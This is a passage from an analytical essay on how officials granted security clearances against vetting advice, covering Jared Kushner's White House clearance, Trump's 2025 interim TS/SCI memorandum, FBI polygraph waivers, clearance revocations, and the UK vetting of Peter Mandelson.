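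Even then, Kushner did not get the SCI access he had applied for. The White House could grant him a Top Secret clearance, but the CIA decided whether senior White House staff could see SCI. According to the NBC News sources, CIA officers balked when they read his file, and one called the White House security division to ask how he had got even a Top Secret clearance. Newbold's testimony about a query from another agency is consistent with this. In July 2018, two unnamed people told the Washington Post that Kushner's lack of SCI access had at times kept him from seeing parts of the president's daily brief. NBC's sources said he still lacked it in January 2019.

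Trump could also have overruled the CIA, but none of these reports suggests that he did. So for at least eight months after Kushner received his final clearance, an agency outside the White House kept its most sensitive material from someone the president reportedly wanted cleared.

### Second judgement or pressure from above

A director who reverses a refusal may have judged the file better than his staff did. Newbold said that by 2019 some of the office's adjudicators had never had adjudication training, and even experienced ones can be too cautious. But the director may instead be giving his superiors what they want. The clearance is the same in either case, so only the records around it can show why he reversed the refusal.

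| Record | What it would help to show | What is known in Kushner's case |
|---|---|---|
| The adjudicators' summary | Whether they had good grounds to refuse | Two unfavourable recommendations, according to Newbold; the contents are secret |
| Written mitigation for each concern | Whether the director had dealt with the grounds for refusal | One line covering all of them, according to Newbold |
| A reason for accepting the remaining risk | Whether somebody weighed the risk against the need for him | None reported |
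| A note of who asked for the approval | Whether there was pressure from above | Kelly's memo, according to unnamed sources |
| Conditions on access | Whether anyone limited the remaining risk | McGahn's limit of interim Secret in February; none reported in May |

Written mitigation would be the most useful of these, because Kline would have had to write it at the time and another adjudicator could check it. Newbold told the staff that she had looked only "briefly" at his entry in Official 1's file, so he may have written more than she remembered. She had also mitigated some aspects of the case herself. Under the adjudicative guidelines, an outside business need not be disqualifying if it poses no conflict or the person gives it up, and a foreign contact may not matter if it is infrequent.

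But if the line Newbold quoted was all Kline wrote, it is a poor answer. Nearly everything investigators learn about a newcomer to government happened "prior to Federal service", so the same reason would clear almost anybody. It might settle concerns about a business the official had since given up, but it does much less to settle concerns about foreign influence, because a relationship with a foreign investor does not end when somebody takes a government job. Groves's reason for clearing Oppenheimer was just as short, but he said the project needed Oppenheimer despite the risk. In the line Newbold recalled, Kline did not explain why the White House needed Official 1.

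For most of the 25 people, a lenient director is a more likely explanation than pressure. Few were important enough for anyone to press their case, and Newbold considered no more than five of the cases very serious. In Kushner's case the evidence points more towards pressure, if the newspapers described Kelly's memo correctly, because a chief of staff has little reason to record that he was "ordered" to do something routine. Kline may still have approved Kushner on his own judgement, and an order from Trump would have been lawful anyway.

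In a second letter, dated 1 April, Cummings requested the records that could have settled the matter: Newbold's list, adjudication summaries and any memos recording the reasons for decisions on nine named people, including Kushner and Porter. The White House had given the committee's staff a 90-minute briefing and let them read a few guidance documents. In July, Cummings said the White House had not produced "even one document", according to The Hill's *Career officials rebut claims of White House interference in security clearance process*.

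Cipollone, the White House Counsel, argued that Congress had no legitimate need for individual security files and that there was no precedent for sharing them. He had a point about privacy, since applicants may be less candid on the SF-86 if they expect politicians to read it. His claim about precedent was weaker, because the year before, the House Oversight and Judiciary Committees had obtained a summary of an interview from Kushner's background investigation, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Chairman Cummings Issues Statement on White House Refusal to Produce Documents*.

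Cummings attached a list of laws that the committee might consider. One would require the White House to notify Congress in writing whenever somebody granted access against the advice of career security officials, and to explain why the clearance was necessary and how it had overruled the advice. Trump could still have cleared Kushner under such a law.

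## The White House, 2025: Top Secret access by presidential list

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump issued a memorandum granting interim TS/SCI access to everyone on a list that the White House Counsel would draw up. The White House security office had no say in who received this access. In Trump's first term, that office had decided who got a clearance, although Kline sometimes overruled his own adjudicators.

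### The four clauses

In the first clause of his memorandum to the White House Counsel (Federal Register, 2025), Trump ordered the Counsel to give the security office a list of personnel who were "hereby immediately granted" interim clearances for up to six months. Because Trump granted the clearances himself by signing the memorandum, people on the list needed no one else's approval.

The second clause gives the same people immediate access to the buildings and technology they need for their jobs. The third lets the Counsel add names "as necessary", with no cap on the number and no end date, so a measure for staff arriving on the first day became a standing power. The fourth lets the Counsel revoke anyone's interim clearance, also "as necessary".

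| | Ordinary interim clearance | January 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | Security personnel authorised by the agency head | The president, to people the White House Counsel lists |
| Checks beforehand | A completed SF-86, a favourable review of it, and FBI and other government records | None mentioned |
| Full investigation | The agency must request it and speed it up | Not mentioned |
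| Reason | A justification with each grant | One reason for everybody |
| What the holder may see | Identified categories needed for the job | TS/SCI, with no categories named |
| Time limit | One year for SCI | Six months, with nothing about renewal |
| Who may withdraw it | The agency, on unfavourable information | The White House Counsel |

The biggest change is that no preliminary check is required. NOTUS's *Trump's Rush List for Security Clearances Poses Risks* reported that staff were getting access without any of the usual background checks. That fairly describes what the text requires, but the text doesn't forbid checks either. David Warrington, the White House Counsel, could have insisted on a completed SF-86 and an FBI records check before he listed anyone, and nobody has published evidence of what he did.

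Skipping the checks would have saved little time. Defence contractors' staff typically get an interim clearance within five to ten days of submitting a properly completed form. A new White House aide could have waited that long, and the security office would at least have learned of any criminal record.

The memorandum also put a lawyer, White House Counsel Warrington, in charge of a security judgement. He had to choose the names and was the only official expressly given the power to remove them, so any revocation would mean reversing his own choice. White House Counsels have sometimes been cautious about clearances, as Don McGahn was about Jared Kushner's in 2018, but McGahn was commenting on a case that other people had investigated.

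The time limit was fairly strict. Six months from 20 January 2025 is 181 days, one day longer than the limit John Kelly set in 2018 and about half the maximum for SCI. Kelly, however, made any extension depend on the investigation's findings, so an investigation had to have begun before access could be extended.

None of this makes the memorandum unlawful, since a president may make exceptions to the ordinary rules.

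### The backlog as a reason

Trump's stated reason was a backlog "created by the Biden Administration". He wrote that people without clearances could not enter the White House complex or use its technology, and so could not do the jobs he had hired them for.

Lindy Kyzer, a former Defense Department civilian who works for ClearanceJobs, thought "backlog" was almost certainly the wrong word. In Defense One's *Trump wants a faster security clearance process, too*, she pointed out that the FBI did not have stacks of unworked cases, as the government's main investigations bureau did in 2018. Some of the people concerned might have entered the FBI's queue only days earlier. She thought the order had more to do with Trump's wish to choose who was cleared and when.

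Trump's own team had caused some of the delay. Presidential candidates usually agree on background checks with the FBI before the election, but Trump did not let the bureau start screening his nominees until December, according to Nextgov's *Senior Democrat wants to know who in the Trump White House got*. His team had considered using a private firm instead. The New Republic's *Why Did Natalie Harp Wait Over a Year* adds that the team reportedly failed to submit the clearance requests for incoming staff that the law on presidential transitions requires.

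Still, the underlying problem was real. A former official of the CIA and the National Security Agency, writing in Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, accepted that a new administration cannot leave important posts empty for six or seven months. He cited a Government Accountability Office figure for early 2025, when even the fastest 90 per cent of new Top Secret clearances took 206 days on average. An investigation that began on inauguration day and took that long would have ended in mid-August, after the interim clearance had expired. (The figure covers the whole government, and the FBI's White House cases may have moved faster.)

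The delay is a good argument for interim clearances, which the existing rules already provided, but a much weaker one for dropping the first checks. The same former official distinguished between accepting a known risk and "choosing not to determine what that risk might be".

### Congress and the unpublished list

Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee told NOTUS they had not seen the list and did not know how many people were on it. Republican senators admitted the order could be dangerous, but most defended it, saying the backlog had left Trump little choice.

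Representative Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Warrington asking for the names by 12 February 2025. He also asked for records of any background investigations, and any records of staff with foreign contacts, conflicts of interest or a history of financial impropriety. He could do little to force an answer, because the Republican majority controlled the committee's subpoena power. No reply seems to have become public.

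Two other Democrats, Don Beyer and Ted Lieu, had already proposed a law under which the FBI would make the final decision on clearances for the president's staff. The president could still overrule the FBI but would have to tell Congress within 30 days. Like the notification law on Cummings's list in 2019, the bill would have let Trump keep his authority but required him to disclose each use of it. Congress took no action on the bill.

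### After the six months ended

Interim clearances granted on the first day should have expired by 20 July 2025, but no public record appears to show what happened to them. The White House has not said how many people were on the list, how many names Warrington added later, how many investigations finished in time or how many clearances he revoked. It also has not said whether anyone received a second six-month clearance, which the memorandum neither allows nor rules out.

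The most detailed public account concerns Trump's executive assistant, Natalie Harp. In August 2026 the news channel MS NOW, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that she had gone more than a year without seeking a clearance. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Relationship With Natalie Harp Takes Scandalous Twist*, which summarised the report, the Secret Service, the Counsel's office and security officials all grew alarmed. Trump eventually intervened, and Harp completed the forms and received a clearance "in recent months".

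This account relies on unnamed sources, but the White House did not contradict its main claim. A senior White House official told MS NOW that Harp had received several extensions to complete her paperwork. Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, said that Harp "has a security clearance like everyone else". That was true by then, but Leavitt did not address the previous year.

It is unclear whether Harp was ever on Warrington's list, as the former intelligence official in Homeland Security Newswire wrote only that she may have been. If she was on it from the first day, her interim clearance should have expired in July 2025, and either somebody renewed it or her access continued without one. If she was never on it, showing her any classified material bypassed the clearance rules, unless Trump himself decided to show it to her. Under the ordinary rules she could not have held an interim clearance,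 because the first requirement is a completed SF-86.

The extensions suggest that the forms had a deadline, and so that the White House expected its new staff to go through a normal investigation. Kyzer had read the six-month limit the same way. But the officials who worried about Harp apparently could not enforce the deadline against someone who worked at the president's side, and Trump had to intervene before she filled in the forms.

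Nobody has shown that Harp received or disclosed classified information while she had no clearance. Former officials objected mainly to how close she was to it. Richard Painter, chief ethics lawyer to President George W. Bush, gave the example of an aide sitting in the cabin of Air Force One while the president discusses a strike on Iran by telephone. International Business Times UK's *Trump Aide Natalie Harp's Access to Trump Under Fire* quotes him as saying that "right then and there she needs a security clearance." A security office that withholds a login from an uncleared aide still can't stop her from overhearing the president.

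White House officials had the FBI's findings on Rob Porter and could have acted on them, but according to the reports, nobody began investigating Harp for more than a year. Her eventual clearance suggests that investigators found nothing serious, but nobody could have known that while she was working without a clearance.

### USAID's security officials

Less than two weeks after the memorandum, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, wanted to enter restricted areas at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran foreign aid. The Associated Press reported on 2 February 2025, citing a current and a former official, that the agency's two top security officials had refused because the DOGE staff did not have high enough clearances. The administration put both security officials on leave. The former official said that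 DOGE staff did get in and reached classified information, including intelligence reports.

Katie Miller, who was joining DOGE, denied on social media that anybody had seen classified material without a proper clearance. Her statement and the officials' account may both be true. DOGE was formally part of the Executive Office of the President, so Warrington could have put its staff on his list, and they might have held interim TS/SCI clearances that USAID's security officials did not know about or did not accept. Outsiders would need the list, or the clearance records of the staff who sought entry, to know whether they did.

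Even a valid clearance would not have been enough for access, because Executive Order 12968 also requires a need-to-know, and officials are expected under the order to challenge doubtful requests. If the AP's sources were right, the two officials did roughly that and lost their posts for it, at least temporarily. Other security officers would likely conclude that refusing such requests was riskier for their careers than granting them.

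### Polygraph waivers at the FBI

FBI Director Kash Patel waived the polygraph requirement in the vetting of three senior staff members, according to a ProPublica investigation that Defense One ran as *FBI Director Kash Patel waived polygraph tests for deputy, senior staff* (2025). They were Dan Bongino, the deputy director; Marshall Yates, who handled relations with Congress; and Nicole Rucker, Patel's personal assistant. None had worked at the FBI before. All three then obtained SCI access, according to people familiar with their clearances.

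The FBI has required all applicants to take a polygraph since 1994. The machine records heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks about drugs, crime, foreign contacts and the mishandling of secrets. An analyst then decides whether the readings indicate deception, and if they are inconclusive, the applicant can try again the next day. Officials told ProPublica that Yates and Rucker had not cleared the exam. Reporters could not establish whether Bongino had taken one, and a former senior official said that Patel might have exempted him in advance.

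FBI spokesman Ben Williamson replied that it was "false that the individuals you referenced failed polygraphs." His statement and ProPublica's account could both be true, because an inconclusive result is technically not a failure, though it does not meet the FBI's standard. Williamson called the article "riddled with falsehoods" but did not answer when ProPublica asked which parts were false. He had first said that the three were "not required" to take the test because they were political appointees. Four lawyers told ProPublica that such appointees get no automatic exemption, and the FBI's own guidelines require a polygraph for employment.

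Bongino called the claim that the FBI had hired him without a background check "a complete fabrication." He said that he had met every background check requirement for his post and had held a clearance for more than ten years while protecting presidents, presumably during his time in the Secret Service. But the Washington Examiner's *Bongino slams ‘nonsensical’ report that Patel waived his FBI polygraph exam* noted that he did not explicitly mention the polygraph. The FBI can also learn little from an old clearance about what someone has done since, an objection Newbold had raised at the White House.

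In September 2025, before the article appeared, Senator Dick Durbin had asked Patel whether anyone on his senior team had received "disqualifying alerts" on a polygraph. Patel refused to answer. When Durbin asked whether he or the attorney general had granted a waiver, Patel said, "I have to get back to you." A person familiar with the matter told ProPublica that the FBI had not responded to the committee's questions about polygraphs.

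Waivers can be reasonable. Experts dispute how well the polygraph works, and a director may be right to disregard an unclear result from someone he believes is honest. One former official knew of only one waiver in seven years under Patel's predecessor, Christopher Wray, and it was for an outside expert whose results were inconclusive. But Patel still seems to trust the test. Former employees told ProPublica that the FBI had recently used it to ask senior staff whether they had criticised him.

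If the officials described Yates's and Rucker's results correctly, their waivers were overrides. An advance exemption for Bongino would be closer to a deviation, the formal exception for a gap in the investigation. No record of the reasons is public in any of the three cases. An employee of the FBI's Security Division filed a formal complaint alleging that the waivers broke agency policy, and the Justice Department's inspector general also received a complaint about them.

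Rucker had started work in the director's suite on 20 January 2025 with no clearance, a former employee said. At first Robert Turner, then the deputy head of the Security Division, escorted her in from the lobby. Williamson said that the FBI escorts people like this "all the time". Escorting partly answers Trump's complaint that uncleared staff could not enter the building, since it lets people in without giving them access to secrets. Relying on it for six months would slow the White House's work.

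In June 2026 Trump went further, announcing that Bill Pulte, a housing regulator who reportedly had no security clearance, would become acting Director of National Intelligence. The director's office requested a background check on Pulte only several days later, according to CNN's sources as reported by Tekin (2026) in *Trump's newly announced intel director had no security clearance, report says*. The director has the final say on access to SCI, so Pulte would soon have authority over the result of his own check.

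### Clearances revoked without adjudication

Trump used the same authority to take access away. On the day he signed the memorandum, he revoked any clearances still held by the former intelligence officials who signed a 2020 letter suggesting that material from Hunter Biden's laptop was Russian disinformation. The Washington Times (2025) counted 51 signatories and noted that nobody knew how many still had clearances. Trump also revoked the clearance of John Bolton, a former national security adviser, over a book that he said contained sensitive information. A second memorandum, in March 2025, named 15 people, including Joe Biden, Antony Blinken and Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, according to PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* and the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*. One of the 15 was Mark Zaid, a lawyer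 who needed a clearance for his work and had represented the whistleblower behind Trump's first impeachment.

Zaid sued, and on 23 December 2025 Judge Amir Ali blocked the government from applying the March memorandum to him. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Ali accepted that under *Egan* courts may not second-guess predictions about national security, but held that they may still ask whether the government used a constitutional procedure. The government had given Zaid no individual process. Ali also found that the revocation was likely retaliation for Zaid's choice of clients, which the First Amendment forbids. *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government restored the clearance while it appealed, but left open the possibility that agencies would revoke it again for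 new reasons.

The appeals court heard the case on 14 May 2026, together with appeals over Trump's orders against several law firms. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer argued a president could revoke a clearance because of the holder's race or religion, or for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe, and no court could review it. He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, who had earlier represented Kushner, argued that Trump had decided first and left the agencies to carry the decision out, with no investigation, interview or chance to appeal. The Knight Institute, which filed a brief supporting Zaid, lists the case as argued and awaiting a decision, so Ali's order is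 the latest ruling on Zaid's clearance.

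## The British embassy in Washington, 2024–2026: Peter Mandelson's vetting

On 28 January 2025, British vetting officers recommended refusing Peter Mandelson the clearance he needed as ambassador to the United States. The Foreign Office granted it the next day. Keir Starmer, the prime minister who had chosen Mandelson, did not hear about the recommendation until April 2026. By then he had dismissed Mandelson over his close links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

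Mandelson was a former Labour cabinet minister, a member of the House of Lords and a founder of Global Counsel, a consultancy that advised large companies. Unlike most people who become ambassadors, he did not already hold a clearance, and Starmer announced his appointment before anyone had vetted him.

Much of the evidence is public because in February 2026 the House of Commons passed a "humble address", a motion that demands papers from the government. By July ministers had released more than 1,500 pages, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee, the group of MPs that oversees the Foreign Office. Ministers have not released the vetting file.

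### Who decides a British clearance

The government created United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office, in January 2017 as its single vetting provider. Until then, a defence organisation and a Foreign Office one had done most of the vetting, according to the National Audit Office. Ambassadors need developed vetting (DV), the clearance for regular access to the most sensitive material. Applicants fill in a questionnaire and answer interview questions on subjects including their money, business connections and sexual history.

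A vetting officer at UKSV then makes a judgement, which is final for many departments. The Foreign Office and about half a dozen others treated it as advice and made their own decisions. Sir Olly Robbins, who became the Foreign Office's permanent under-secretary (its most senior civil servant) in January 2025, described this arrangement to MPs in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). In American terms, UKSV investigated and made the first adjudication, and the Foreign Office made the final one.

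The Foreign Office's personnel security team normally made that final decision, after reading UKSV's report and considering whether the department could manage the risks. Robbins defended this freedom by saying that people who join the Foreign Office tend to have many foreign contacts, which vetting officers look at closely. He said the embassy in Beijing could manage different risks from the Food Standards Agency.

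UKSV officers record their view on a form. The UK government's *Publication regarding events surrounding the granting of Developed Vetting to Peter Mandelson* (2026) reproduces a blank copy. The officer writes a brief assessment, then ticks a level of concern (low, moderate or high) and one of three outcomes: approval, approval with risk management, or "Clearance Denied or Withdrawn". The last label is confusing in a Foreign Office case, because ticking it did not itself deny clearance.

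### An announcement before the vetting

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 November 2024 | Simon Case, the cabinet secretary, advises Starmer to settle clearances before confirming a choice |
| 20 December 2024 | The government announces Mandelson's appointment |
| 23 December 2024 | Vetting begins |
| 20 January 2025 | Donald Trump takes office; Robbins takes over at the Foreign Office |
| 28 January 2025 | UKSV recommends refusal |
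| 29 January 2025 | The Foreign Office decides to grant clearance, and records the decision the next day |
| September 2025 | Starmer dismisses Mandelson |
| 14 April 2026 | Officials tell Starmer about UKSV's recommendation |

Case, then Britain's most senior civil servant, gave his advice 39 days before the announcement. The vetting took 36 days, over Christmas. If Starmer had settled on Mandelson by mid-November and vetting had started at once, UKSV might have finished just before the announcement. That assumes the vetting would have been equally fast, which depended on priority treatment. Robbins said the Foreign Office used one of the limited number of "tickets" it has each year to put a case at the front of UKSV's queue.

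By the time UKSV finished, the government had sent Mandelson's name to the King and announced him publicly. It had also obtained the *agrément*, the host country's formal acceptance of an ambassador, from the outgoing Biden administration with one working day to spare. Robbins told the MPs that withdrawing Mandelson after that would have damaged relations with the United States, and that the incoming Trump administration might well have commented publicly.

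Robbins said that when he arrived, colleagues told him the Cabinet Office had thought vetting Mandelson unnecessary because he was a member of the House of Lords and a Privy Counsellor (a formal adviser to the monarch, usually a senior politician), and because Starmer already knew the risks. The Foreign Office insisted on vetting him and won the argument before Christmas. Robbins was not there at the time, but his account fits the committee's later conclusion, based on the released messages, that officials seemed to be looking for reasons not to bother with vetting.

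He also said that nothing he had seen in writing made the appointment conditional on clearance. Officials did prepare a press line on 20 December describing the appointment as "subject to the usual processes", according to the Cabinet Office's *Return to an Address of the Honourable the House of Commons* (2026). But they wrote it to answer questions about Mandelson's business interests, and it did not mention vetting.

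The prime minister's office, known as No. 10, had asked the Foreign Office to make the arrangements "at pace" and complete the handover before Trump's inauguration. The Foreign Office granted the clearance nine days after the inauguration, so refusing it would have added to the delay as well as overturned the prime minister's choice.

### Access before clearance

Mandelson could start work without waiting for clearance. The Foreign Office gave him a "Fit and Proper Person" exemption, which let him enter its building and see material classified up to Secret. Robbins said that Mandelson also had access to low-classification computer systems and that officials occasionally gave him more highly classified briefings on particular matters.

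There was a sensible case for this. An ambassador due to arrive within weeks of a new president has a lot to learn, and officials who choose each sensitive briefing separately expose much less than they would by granting general access. The American rules on interim clearances call for similar restrictions.

It is unknown what officials checked before granting the exemption. The Cabinet Office had produced a due diligence report on Mandelson, but it dealt with his reputation and fitness for the job. If security staff also ran preliminary checks, the exemption was in effect an interim clearance. If they did not, giving him the more highly classified briefings looks closer to bypassing vetting, although someone with authority may have approved each one.

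Mike Wood, a Conservative MP, asked how many people without the necessary clearance had received the exemption in 2025, and whether any guidance covered it. The government replied only that it does not comment on security matters, according to UK Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026). A hostile state could probably learn little from a yearly total.

### From "high concern" to "leaning against"

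UKSV's officer ticked the two most serious boxes on Mandelson's form, "High Concern" and "Clearance Denied or Withdrawn", but the case was described in the form's text as "very borderline".

Those entries are less contradictory than they look, because an officer with only three outcomes to choose from has to tick the same box whether they favour refusal narrowly or without any doubt. The nearest alternative was approval with risk management, which the Foreign Office then chose. So the two bodies apparently disagreed about whether the risks could be managed well enough, and the officer who had studied the file thought, by a small margin, that they could not.

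Ian Collard, the Foreign Office's head of security, took the case to Robbins on 29 January, when Robbins had been in the job for nine days. Robbins remembered an oral briefing with no documents. He recalled hearing that UKSV considered the case borderline and was "leaning against" clearance, but accepted that the department might want to grant it. He also recalled hearing that the Foreign Office's security staff believed they could manage the most serious risks, and that the risks had nothing to do with Epstein. They discussed how the risks would be managed, and Robbins backed the recommendation to grant clearance.

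Robbins testified that he had never seen a UKSV document about anyone but himself, and that he first saw a form like this one when the government published the template. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the committee, asked him several times whether "leaning against" meant the same as "clearance denied", but he would say only that "leaning against" was what he had heard. Robbins was recalling a short meeting nearly fifteen months later, after losing his job over it, but the words "very borderline" on the form give his account some support.

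The label "high concern" seems not to have reached Robbins. That could have affected his decision, since a borderline case deserves more attention when the risks are serious. Robbins said the staff had explained the individual risks to him, which would matter more than the label if they did it fully. No outsider can check whether they did, because he made no note of his reasoning and said the details were too sensitive for the computer system available to him.

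The Foreign Office recorded its decision on 30 January. Robbins said the record lists the mitigations and names the security directorate as the decision-maker. He described his own part as a "sense check", though he accepted that he was accountable. He refused to tell the MPs whether the record mentioned that UKSV had advised the opposite. Ministers and No. 10 learned only that Mandelson had his clearance.

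As far as Robbins knew, Mandelson later received access to STRAP material, the British category for the most sensitive intelligence. A separate authority decides who gets that access. A second check of this kind can block someone who has already been cleared, as when the CIA kept Jared Kushner from equivalent American material after the White House cleared him. Robbins was somewhat reassured at the time that the STRAP authorities would look at Mandelson afresh, but he could not tell the committee whether they considered the same concerns as UKSV.

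### Whether Starmer should have known

Starmer said that officials should have told him about UKSV's recommendation, and that he would have stopped the appointment if they had. He learned of it at a meeting on the evening of 14 April 2026, after Catherine Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, read the vetting file while gathering papers for Parliament. According to a note of the meeting that the government published three days later, he had also not known that a department could grant clearance against UKSV's advice.

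Robbins replied that telling him would have broken the rules. Government guidance allowed officials to share UKSV's findings outside the vetting process only in exceptional circumstances, where doing so helped to manage a risk. Candidates disclose debts, affairs and illnesses on the understanding that their managers will not hear about them, and Robbins thought they would stop being candid if senior officials began discussing difficult cases with ministers. He believed ministers could be told the final decision but nothing that came before it.

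After the story broke, the government took a different position on what could be shared. According to Parallel Parliament's *Security Vetting Debate* (2026), Baroness Smith of Basildon, the Leader of the House of Lords, agreed that vetting details should stay with the people doing the vetting, but said the "results and conclusions" should be shared beyond them. The dispute is therefore partly about whether UKSV's recommendation was a private finding or a result to be passed on.

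The government's earlier statements support Robbins's position. On 16 September 2025 Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons that ministers "are not informed of any findings other than the final outcome". Robbins testified that No. 10 had approved that wording and had asked officials to stress how far ministers were from the process. Around the same time he considered reading UKSV's file, and the Cabinet Office at first told him he would need a national security reason. If the head of the department needed such a reason to open the file, he could reasonably believe that he should not describe its contents to the prime minister.

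One committee member, Uma Kumaran, cited an apparent precedent from 1987, when Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that the government had withdrawn the clearance of Sir Maurice Oldfield, a former head of MI6. Robbins answered that the withdrawal was a final outcome, which ministers may always know. His distinction holds, but it oddly means that a prime minister hears about a refusal, which stops the appointment anyway, and not about a serious disagreement that ends in approval.

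Starmer's complaint is strongest for the period after he dismissed Mandelson. He had assured the Commons on 10 September 2025 that "full due process" had been followed, and ministers went on defending the process for months. Someone could have warned them that saying only "he was cleared" left out something important, without revealing anything Mandelson had told the vetters. Robbins appeared before the committee that November and did not mention the recommendation. Thornberry told him the following April that he had given the committee only part of the truth.

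Whether Starmer would have stopped the appointment is harder to judge. By the time he said he would have, it had become a political disaster. In December 2024 he had gone ahead despite a report on Mandelson's reputation and advice to settle the clearance first, and by late January he would have had to withdraw a nominee whom Washington had accepted. A warning from security officials might have influenced him more than one about reputation. But it is unclear whether UKSV's concerns would have been new to him, because Robbins refused to say whether the file contained anything the public did not already know.

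### The pressure from No. 10

Robbins told the committee that No. 10's staff called his office and the Foreign Secretary's very often throughout January. As far as he could recall, they asked only when Mandelson would get his clearance, never whether he would. Nobody at No. 10 contacted Robbins directly about it, and he would not name the officials who called his staff.

He insisted that none of this had affected the decision. He said his security staff would have felt the pressure, but that their advice was "rigorously independent" of it. He pointed out that he could have made his life easier by claiming that No. 10 had forced him to agree. This counts in his favour, since such a claim would have shifted much of the blame to Starmer.

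However, people are poor judges of how pressure affects them, and Robbins knew the consequences of a refusal. He told the MPs that it would have left the Foreign Secretary and the prime minister with a "very, very difficult problem". Groves was in a similar position with Oppenheimer, but he gave the project's need for him as his reason. By his own account, Robbins cleared Mandelson because the department could manage the risks, and the need for Mandelson played no part in the decision.

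Asked whether vetting before the announcement would have changed the result, Robbins said he was confident that his predecessor, Sir Philip Barton, would have reached the same conclusion. He still wished the vetting had come first, because staff could have worked without the pressure and nobody would now need to ask about the pressure's effect.

### More than one departure a month

The Foreign Office has stated that it departed from UKSV's advice more than once a month. Earlier reports had described its decision on Mandelson as extraordinary. On the day the story broke, Elliott wrote in *Peter Mandelson failed security vetting before US role* that departments almost always followed UKSV's recommendations and that overruling one was exceptional.

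That is at least a dozen times a year, though it may still be a small share of the cases, because thousands of Foreign Office staff hold DV and have to renew it. Robbins said disagreements could go in either direction, so some of the departures may have been refusals of people whom UKSV would have cleared. No wider figure is available. In Parallel Parliament's *Public Appointments* (2026), the security minister, Dan Jarvis, was asked how many people had taken up vetted posts against UKSV's recommendation in the past five years. He gave no number and replied that departments were accountable for their own appointments.

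If departures from UKSV's advice were this common, "override" makes the decision sound more dramatic than it was. Robbins objected to the word altogether. He said that UKSV gave advice and the decision belonged to the Foreign Office, so the department did not overrule anyone by making it.

"Override" still fits in its plain sense, because UKSV's vetting officers advised against access and people with the authority to decide granted it. But the Foreign Office's own security specialists recommended granting it, and their chief agreed. In the White House cases that Tricia Newbold reported, by contrast, the director reversed his own adjudicators. Using the same word for both obscures the professional support Mandelson's clearance had inside the department taking the risk.

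The frequency shows that Collard's staff used an established power rather than inventing one for a well-connected man, but not that they used it well in this case. Mandelson's case differed from the usual monthly disagreement in at least one respect, because No. 10 was telephoning about it and presumably did not telephone about the others.

### Dismissals and a settlement

Starmer dismissed Robbins within days of learning about the recommendation. Morgan McSweeney, Starmer's chief of staff, had already resigned and taken the blame for advising him to appoint Mandelson. Starmer later resigned as prime minister, and the scandal played a significant part, according to LBC's *Fresh Mandelson files show Foreign Office defended vetting*.

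In July Robbins began a legal challenge to his dismissal, according to Civil Service World's *Olly Robbins launches legal challenge over Mandelson vetting sacking* (2026). He argued that the prime minister had no statutory power to dismiss the head of the diplomatic service and had followed "no process at all". His union called the dismissal a rash response to a media story, based on a misunderstanding of how vetting worked.

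The government settled out of court in October, for a "six-figure" sum according to the headline of LBC's *Ex-top civil servant Olly Robbins wins 'six-figure' settlement*. In UK Parliament's *Olly Robbins* (2026), Baroness Finn, a Conservative peer, asked why the government had settled and what the dismissal had cost the public. Ministers replied on 3 December, confirming the settlement but declining to comment further. The settlement does not establish that Robbins was right about the vetting rules, since governments settle cases for many reasons, but it does mean that no court will rule on his arguments.

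Mandelson's dismissal is also weak evidence that UKSV was right to recommend refusing him clearance. Starmer dismissed him over his links to Epstein, but Robbins had heard in January 2025 that UKSV's main concerns were about other matters. Collard partly explained this in an email of 11 September 2025, quoted by LBC. He wrote that vetting looks mostly at a person's close contacts in recent years and is not meant as a "retrospective on someone's whole life".

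The police are investigating a separate allegation that Mandelson leaked government information when he was a cabinet minister. They arrested him in February 2026 and had not charged him by late November, according to The Irish Times' *Peter Mandelson* (2026). He denies the allegations. Nobody has publicly shown that he misused classified material as ambassador.

### The missing mitigations

The Foreign Office's defence rests on its claim that it could manage the risks. UKSV's guidance for applicants distinguishes between a clearance with no conditions, one with "aftercare" (continued contact with security staff) and one with caveats or restrictions. In UK Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026), Wood asked which of these Mandelson had received. The government would not tell him and referred him to the papers it had already published.

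Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can read secret material, complained in May 2026 that ministers had withheld UKSV's file without authority, according to Nation.Cymru's *Redactions to Mandelson documents ‘too broad’, says intelligence watchdog*. It also called the use of WhatsApp and insecure systems for government business, and the lack of a record of decisions, "appalling".

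On the clearance, the committee said that overruling security advice "to suit some other objective is not acceptable", and that it had raised the same problem with the previous government. The committee assumed what Robbins disputes. He denies that the Foreign Office had any other objective, and says that its own security staff also gave security advice. The committee's criticism would be stronger if it had explained why UKSV's advice should outweigh theirs.

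The Foreign Affairs Committee criticised the record-keeping more strongly in its July report. The MPs found no audit trail for the decisions that led to the appointment and "no evidence" of what the mitigations were, and concluded that officials had failed to meet the Civil Service Code. Robbins had told them that a record of the mitigations existed. Both statements can be true, since the committee was not allowed to see the vetting file. But if only a few security officials have seen the plan, Parliament cannot tell whether anyone followed it.

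The best evidence about how the Foreign Office managed Mandelson concerns Global Counsel. Robbins treated Mandelson's stake in the firm mainly as a conflict of interest rather than a security risk. He began discussing it with Mandelson a couple of days after the clearance and, with Mandelson's permission, briefed senior embassy staff so they could watch for problems. In a March 2025 memo to the deputy ambassador, he wrote that ideally the firm would have bought Mandelson out.

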